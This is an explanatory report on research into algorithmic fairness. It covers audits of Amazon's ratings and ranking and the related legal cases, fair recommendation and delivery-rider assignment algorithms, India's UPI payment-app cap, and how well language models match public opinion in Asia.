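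The same study found a clearer difference in how Amazon calculates sellers' ratings. If a seller pays Amazon to store and deliver its goods, Amazon may strike out a negative review that is entirely about delivery, so that it no longer counts. Sellers who arrange their own delivery have no such option. Among 4,000 active sellers with over four million reviews, Amazon had struck out between 56% and 82% of the reviews of three stars or fewer for sellers using its full service, depending on the country. With those reviews restored, the median share of positive feedback for these sellers fell by 20 percentage points in India, 11 in the United States, 5 in Germany and 7 in France. In every country except France, it fell below the median for sellers who handled their own delivery.

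Amazon can reasonably argue that sellers shouldn't be blamed for its own late deliveries, though customers may care about late delivery whoever caused it. This argument doesn't cover complaints about wrong or poor-quality products, some of which Amazon also struck out. When 100 people judged 30 of the struck-out reviews against Amazon's stated policy, they disagreed with Amazon's decision in 39% of cases.

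A further survey in India tested how ratings affected people's choice of seller. Respondents chose Cloudtail or Appario 54% of the time when they saw Amazon's published ratings. The share was 29% in a separate group of 50 people who saw ratings with the deleted reviews restored. It was 15% when the survey showed Amazon's published scores but hid how many ratings each seller had received. The number of ratings mostly reflects a seller's size, but customers may reasonably see it as a sign of reliability. Dash and colleagues recommend one rating policy for all sellers.

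### FaiRIR and the ordinary recommendations

Ordinary recommendations can also distribute exposure unfairly on platforms with no brands of their own. In *FaiRIR*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) used film ratings and Amazon reviews of phone accessories to test two standard methods of finding related items. On the Amazon data, a quarter of the products received 75% of the exposure. Only 6% to 7% of products had exposure roughly in line with their average rating, so quality did not explain the imbalance.

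FaiRIR starts from a desired exposure for each item. The platform divides part of the total equally, which acts as a guaranteed minimum, and the rest in proportion to ratings. It can then intervene at one of three stages:

- **Describing items.** Recommenders represent each item as a list of numbers. The first version adjusts these numbers so that items with similar desired exposure move closer together, while keeping related items close.
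- **Measuring similarity.** The second version multiplies the usual similarity score by a factor that shrinks as the gap in desired exposure grows. As printed, the formula would barely change any scores, because each of some 10,000 items has a desired exposure of about 0.0001. The tested version presumably used a different scale.
- **Choosing recommendations.** The third version gives each item a quota of recommendations. It ranks candidates both by relatedness and by remaining quota, combines the two rankings, and removes an item once its quota runs out.

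In one test, the original method gave 11% of items an exposure within 20% of the desired level. Changing the similarity score raised this to 15%, changing the descriptions raised it to 27%, and using quotas raised it to 99%. Dash and colleagues report that the changes often caused little or no reduction in how related the recommendations were or how satisfied users were, which they checked with a survey.

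The quota version needs only the platform's recommendations and the desired exposures, so it can work without access to the original algorithm. But it would not remove the bias found in the battery audit, because that bias came from ads. The paper explicitly excludes cases where a platform has a special relationship with some products.

### What the audits can prove

When a marketplace favours its own products, US courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, and effects also matter under general EU competition law. The practice might harm rivals but also give the marketplace more reason to improve quality or cut prices. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which came into full force in 2024, bans the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from others, and allows no defence based on wider benefits. Unequal ranking is therefore much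 stronger evidence of a breach of that act than of older competition law.

In a paper on competition law written with two legal scholars, Dash and colleagues argue that audits can reveal patterns across thousands of pages and show where a platform's choices differ from customers' preferences. Audits cannot establish why a company chose a design, or whether the design does more harm than good. Surveys are an imperfect benchmark, because years of using Amazon may have shaped what people prefer. The paper does not say whether Amazon broke the law. The Buy Box study, by contrast, calls the review policy a direct violation of the Digital Markets Act, although the rule it quotes is about ranking.

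The 2021 audit covered only two product categories on one national site in a single session, and the later studies relied mainly on popular searches over a few weeks. The battery, Alexa and Buy Box studies used an account with Prime, Amazon's paid membership, so the results may differ for other customers. The researchers had no sales data, so they could not measure how much money rival sellers lost.

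Internal documents can provide the evidence of intent that audits lack. Dash and colleagues cite a 2021 Reuters report that company documents showed Amazon rigging search results in India to promote its own brands. Amazon has consistently denied systematic favouritism. It told Congress that the Buy Box reflects what customers prefer, and that the algorithm does not factor in Amazon's profit or whether a seller uses its delivery service.

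The main US case is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 lawsuit, which accuses Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly. The complaint covers the crowding of search results with ads and the treatment of sellers who use Amazon's delivery service. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) gives 29 March 2027 as the date for a trial before a judge in Seattle. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that in October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether to keep a late-March start, because a delay to a separate California case could push back the others.

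In August 2026 the commission and 22 states filed another suit, alleging that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, as described in Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Amazon (2026) denies harming advertisers and says the average cost per click on its search ads, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024. The suit concerns Amazon's ad pricing, which the audits did not examine.

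The European Commission closed its investigations in December 2022, after Amazon made binding promises to treat sellers equally in the Buy Box and to display a second offer. The Buy Box audit used data from before those changes took effect, so it cannot show whether they worked. In India, investigators for the national competition authority concluded in 2024 that Amazon and its rival Flipkart had favoured selected sellers. Their report was a step towards a ruling by the authority.

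## Delivery pay, payment apps and language models, 2022 to 2026

After the ride-hailing study, Chakraborty and colleagues at IIT Delhi turned to food delivery, where a platform has more freedom in choosing a rider because restaurants need time to cook. If a meal takes ten minutes to prepare, a rider eight minutes away can deliver it as quickly as one four minutes away.

Sending the nearest rider does not use this freedom, and it spreads income unevenly because riders near busy restaurants get one order after another, while those in quiet districts may wait an hour for one.

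### Spreading orders more evenly

In *FairFoody*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022) studied six days of data from a major Indian delivery company in three cities. The busiest city had about 13,400 riders and 159,000 orders a day. The researchers ran the orders through FoodMatch, an existing method that minimises delivery time and mostly picks the nearest rider. The incomes they report are therefore simulated and may differ from what the company paid.

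They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns almost everything. The coefficient for income per hour logged in was between 0.51 and 0.56. The clear difference between high and low earners was where they worked. In one city, for example, the high earners worked mostly in the west, where there were more orders. Time of day did not explain the gap. In two cities the top and bottom quarters of earners worked at similar times, and in the third the low earners worked more lunchtimes.

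FairFoody is designed to give all riders the same income per hour logged in. It counts a minute of driving as 1 unit of income and a minute of waiting at a restaurant as 0.8. Every three minutes, it collects the new orders and groups some that one rider could carry together. It considers only riders whose distance from the restaurant is within a set multiple of the nearest rider's. For each possible pairing of a rider with an order or group, it calculates what the rider's hourly income would be after the delivery and subtracts the current lowest hourly income of any rider. It then chooses the set of pairings with the smallest total difference.

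Suppose a meal needs ten minutes to cook and another ten to reach the customer. Two riders have each been logged in for 100 minutes. Rider A is four minutes from the restaurant and has earned 60 units, while rider B is eight minutes from it and has earned 20. Either could deliver the meal in 20 minutes. The order would bring A's income to 0.66 units a minute and B's to 0.33, so FairFoody chooses B, even though B has to drive four minutes more than A would.

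| City | Inequality, FoodMatch | Inequality, FairFoody | Delivery time, FoodMatch | Delivery time, FairFoody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.518 | 0.035 | 15.2 min | 15.4 min |
| B | 0.512 | 0.047 | 15.4 min | 15.5 min |
| C | 0.562 | 0.035 | 16.0 min | 16.2 min |

Inequality fell by more than 90% in every city, and average delivery time rose by at most 12 seconds. The ride-hailing method, applied to the same orders and set to consider only drivers' equality, reduced inequality only to about 0.32. Under that method, 12% of orders in one city and 23% in another also arrived later than the promised 45 minutes.

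Between 71% and 79% of riders earned more under FairFoody on any given day, at the expense of the highest earners. In City B, orders over six days fell from 264 to 115 for a rider at the 95th percentile and rose from 33 to 61 for the median rider. Riders who lost income and riders who gained it differed by only 11 to 68 seconds in how far they exceeded the fastest possible delivery time, which supports the view that high earners owed their income more to location than to skill.

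These results did not show how much extra driving FairFoody required. A few months later, much the same team found in *Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) that FairFoody's riders worked 29% to 41% longer than FoodMatch's to deliver the same orders, because they came from further away. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 48% to 58%. Riders earn by time worked in these simulations, so the platform's pay bill in City B rose by 41%. Part of the riders' gain therefore came from extra driving, for which they buy their own fuel, rather than from sharing income more fairly.

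### Building in a minimum wage

FairRec had compared its minimum exposure to a minimum wage. Nair and colleagues designed Work4Food, an algorithm that guarantees delivery riders a minimum wage. Platforms typically pay per delivery, and riders in City B spent only about a quarter of their logged-in time on orders. Fairwork, an organisation that monitors labour standards, had found that no food delivery platform in India guaranteed the local minimum wage, even to riders who worked more than ten hours a day.

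Work4Food promises each rider paid work for a fraction g of the time they are logged in. It sets pay so that this amount of work earns the minimum wage:

pay per hour of work = minimum hourly wage / g.

If a rider gets less work than promised, the platform pays for the missing hours. Suppose the minimum wage is 60 rupees an hour and g is 0.25, so an hour of work pays 240 rupees. A rider who logs in for eight hours is guaranteed two hours of work, or 480 rupees. If the rider gets only an hour and a half of work, they earn 360 rupees and the platform adds 120.

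The platform spends the least when g equals the share of logged-in time that riders spend working. If riders log in for 1,000 hours and work for 250 of them, setting g at 0.2 pays 300 rupees per hour of work and costs the platform 75,000 rupees. Setting g at 0.25 pays 240 rupees per hour and costs 60,000. Raising g further saves nothing more, because top-ups replace the lost wages. It also lets the work itself become less evenly spread, so Nair and colleagues set g at 0.25 in a case like this.

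When assigning orders, the algorithm treats work within a rider's guarantee as free, because the platform must pay for it anyway. It adds a cost for work beyond the guarantee and a penalty for delays to customers. In City B, average delivery time was 16.7 minutes, compared with 15.9 under FoodMatch, and inequality fell from 0.63 to 0.11. Riders worked slightly less than under FoodMatch.

Nair and colleagues report that Work4Food costs a platform up to 25% less than the other two methods if the platform owes riders the same guarantee under each. At the same hourly rate for work, Work4Food cost about 6% more in City B than FoodMatch with no guarantee. A platform that offers no guarantee today would therefore pay more to add one, and more still if it had to raise its rates to reach the minimum wage. The formula also doesn't deduct riders' spending on fuel and repairs, so their income after these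 expenses could still fall below the minimum.

When a platform must pay the minimum wage for every logged-in hour, each idle rider costs it money, so it has a reason to limit how many log in. Work4Food can use the time, the place, and the numbers of riders and orders to predict how much work a rider will get, and refuse the login if the predicted pay is too low. This reduced top-ups by as much as 70% and lengthened deliveries by less than a minute. Average work per rider rose from 1.70 to 1.94 hours in City A but hardly changed in the other two cities, which suggests that the rule turned away few riders there. Riders refused a login would earn nothing, and many riders in India have no other job.

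### Asking riders, and assigning orders one at a time

Singh, Das and Chakraborty (2023), in *FairAssign*, criticised both algorithms for trying to help riders without consulting them. FairFoody could send riders around a city with no food to carry, and Work4Food could leave them with no say over when they worked. The researchers interviewed 30 riders in two Indian cities, all men in their twenties and thirties. Each could collect orders only in a zone chosen when he joined. Twenty-six were willing to change zones from day to day if the zones were near home and the platform paid for the journey.

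FairAssign gives each rider a probability of working in each zone and draws the day's assignments from these probabilities. Riders who live close together get similar probabilities, and so similar chances of working in a busy zone. The method minimises travel and keeps the number of riders in each zone within limits. It makes the process fair before anyone knows the day's orders, but it does not directly control riders' earnings.

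Orders arrive without warning during the day, and FairFoody and Work4Food both collect them in three-minute batches. Singh, Kumar and Chakraborty (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Online Service with k Servers*, instead assigned each order as it came in, aiming to raise the income of the worst-off rider. Their algorithm gives the order to the lowest earner who can reach the restaurant in time. It also assumes that idle riders drift towards the nearest restaurant, which makes more of them eligible. In a test with 1,034 orders and 650 riders working their real shifts, 223 riders earned nothing, compared with 268 under FairFoody and 379 under FoodMatch. The worst-off rider earned nothing under every method. Choosing the lowest earner without assuming drift also left 223 riders with no income, but 35 orders went unserved instead of 30. With fewer than two orders per rider, there may have been too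 little work for any assignment rule to give every rider an income.

### A cap on payment apps

Chakraborty later worked on spreading payments among apps, which benefits companies rather than individual workers. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) transfers money instantly between bank accounts and handles more than 21 billion payments a month. People can choose among 77 apps, but in October 2026 PhonePe handled 45.1% of payments and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). A failure at either could disrupt a large part of the country's payments. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, announced in 2020 that no app should handle more than 30% of payments over any three months.

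Hota, Asudeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Distribution of Digital Payments*, calculated how many new app installations would make it possible to meet the cap. Their model is a network that links each user to the apps already on their phone and to the apps they could install. Each user has a number of payments to make, and each app has a maximum number it can handle. The task is to assign every payment to an app within these limits, with as few new installations as possible.

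Suppose seven people have only app A installed. One makes 40 payments and the other six make 10 each. If each app can handle at most 30 payments, 70 of the 100 must move to apps B, C and D. If the heavy user makes 30 payments on app A, that person needs one new app for the other 10, and the six light users need one each, for a total of seven installations. If three light users stay on app A instead, the other three can install B and the heavy user can install C and D, for a total of five, which is the fewest possible.

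Finding the minimum is easy here, but Hota and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof uses a case where the apps have just enough room and each user may install only one. Solving it means sorting the users into groups of three that make exactly equal numbers of payments, a well-known hard problem. They say the problem is hard even with three apps, but this proof needs the number of apps to grow with the number of users.

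The researchers therefore use a shortcut that serves light users first. It fills the apps people already have and adds new ones only for the payments left over. An online version handles payments as they arrive, without knowing about later payments.

| Payments | Fewest possible installations | Shortcut | Online version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| 398,107 | 90 | 93 | 690 |
| 1,000,000 | 198 | 198 | 2,031 |
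| 39,810,717 | 7,676 | 7,676 | 320,510 |
| 100,000,000 | not solved | 6,599 | 738,726 |

The shortcut matched the minimum number of installations at five of the six scales where the researchers could calculate one, and needed three more at the other, so the paper's claim that it comes within one or two at every scale is slightly wrong. The results are still very close to the minimum, but the shortcut knows every payment in advance. The online version needed about six new installations for every ten users. It also delays heavy users' payments while it serves others, which would be hard to accept in a system built for instant payment. Without the delay, it needed 8% more installations.

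UPI records are not public, so the researchers used payments from Rabobank, a Dutch bank, and assigned Indian apps to users in proportion to each app's market share. A few accounts were extremely active. At the 30% cap, after everyone had used the apps they already had, 0.13% of users still had 20 million payments left over, or roughly 13,000 each. Having these few users install more apps solves much of the problem. If UPI payments are spread more evenly among users, many more people would need another app.

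Installing an app also changes nothing until its owner uses it. Hota and colleagues suggest alerts and rewards such as cashback to encourage people to switch. Under the official plan, by contrast, an app that reaches the cap must stop signing up new users but can keep its existing ones, so nobody's payments move to another app. To comply, PhonePe would have to lose about 15 percentage points of market share and Google Pay about 2.

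The payments corporation has already postponed the deadline for the cap twice, most recently to 31 December 2026. Officials had hoped that a new fee on merchants would give smaller apps money to attract customers. The fee was due to start on 15 October for some payments above 2,000 rupees, according to Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026). A week before that date, the government was considering a delay of a few months, VCCircle reported in *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout* (2026). The fee had not taken effect by 30 November. Business Standard reported that another postponement of the cap was likely but the corporation had not decided.

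PhonePe disputes the need for a cap. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, argues that rivals have plenty of room to grow because 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI. Its co-founder Rahul Chari calls the risk of a system-wide failure "a solved engineering problem" and says users can replace one app with another. Switching apps during an outage works best for people who already have a second one set up, and the installations in the model would provide that.

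### Language models and public opinion in Asia

Chakraborty has also studied whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, reflect the opinions of people in Asia. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" to mean agreement between a model's answers and a population's views, rather than whether the model is safe or follows instructions.

The researchers used three Pew Research Center surveys on religion and society, covering 12 countries and territories including India, Japan, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. They asked five models the multiple-choice questions in English and local languages: GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3. These are all small or low-cost models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

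For each question, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave to each answer and compared it with the share of people who chose that answer. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose four answers that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a model gives them 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. The main score, representativeness, depends on how much probability would have to move along the scale, and how far, for the two to match. Here it is 81%, and a perfect match is 100%. A model that gave every answer 25% would score 83% without reflecting any opinion, so scores around 90% are less impressive than they look.

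GPT-4o-Mini scored 90.2% on questions that mentioned religion and 95.2% on others. Gemini scored 89.9% and 94.6%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models represent opinion on religion less well than opinion on other subjects, but their more detailed figures weaken this claim.

| Type of question | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious questions | 92.8% | 89.5% |
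| Demographics | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

The scores reported for all non-religious questions match those for government and politics, the best category, so they appear to leave out the weaker categories. Neither model scored lowest on religion. On the paper's two other measures of difference, GPT-4o-Mini did about as well on religious questions as on the others, and Gemini did slightly better on them.

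Asking in the local language sometimes brought a model's answers closer to local opinion. For Gemma in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala reduced one measure of difference from 0.47 to 0.32, where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones. The other measure barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.47. Llama's difference from opinion in Taiwan was 0.81 even in Chinese, although the same table lists its representativeness as 95%. Conclusions about a model can therefore depend heavily on the researchers' choice of measure or questions.

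*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compares language models with American and Indian opinion on 94 questions about values. Global models were closer to American opinion. Most models built for Indian languages were about equally close to both, and none showed a statistically significant lean towards India. Prompts designed to bring out Indian views made little difference to the Indian-language models.

Shankar and colleagues also tested for stereotypes. In one test, GPT-4o-Mini chose whether a positive or a negative scenario about an Indian religious group was more plausible. It leaned towards the negative scenarios for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and towards the positive ones for Hindus and two other minorities, Sikhs and Christians.

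The paper treats matching public opinion more closely and reducing stereotypes as parts of the same goal, but the two can conflict. If many people in a country distrust a religious minority, a model that perfectly matches their survey answers will reproduce that distrust.
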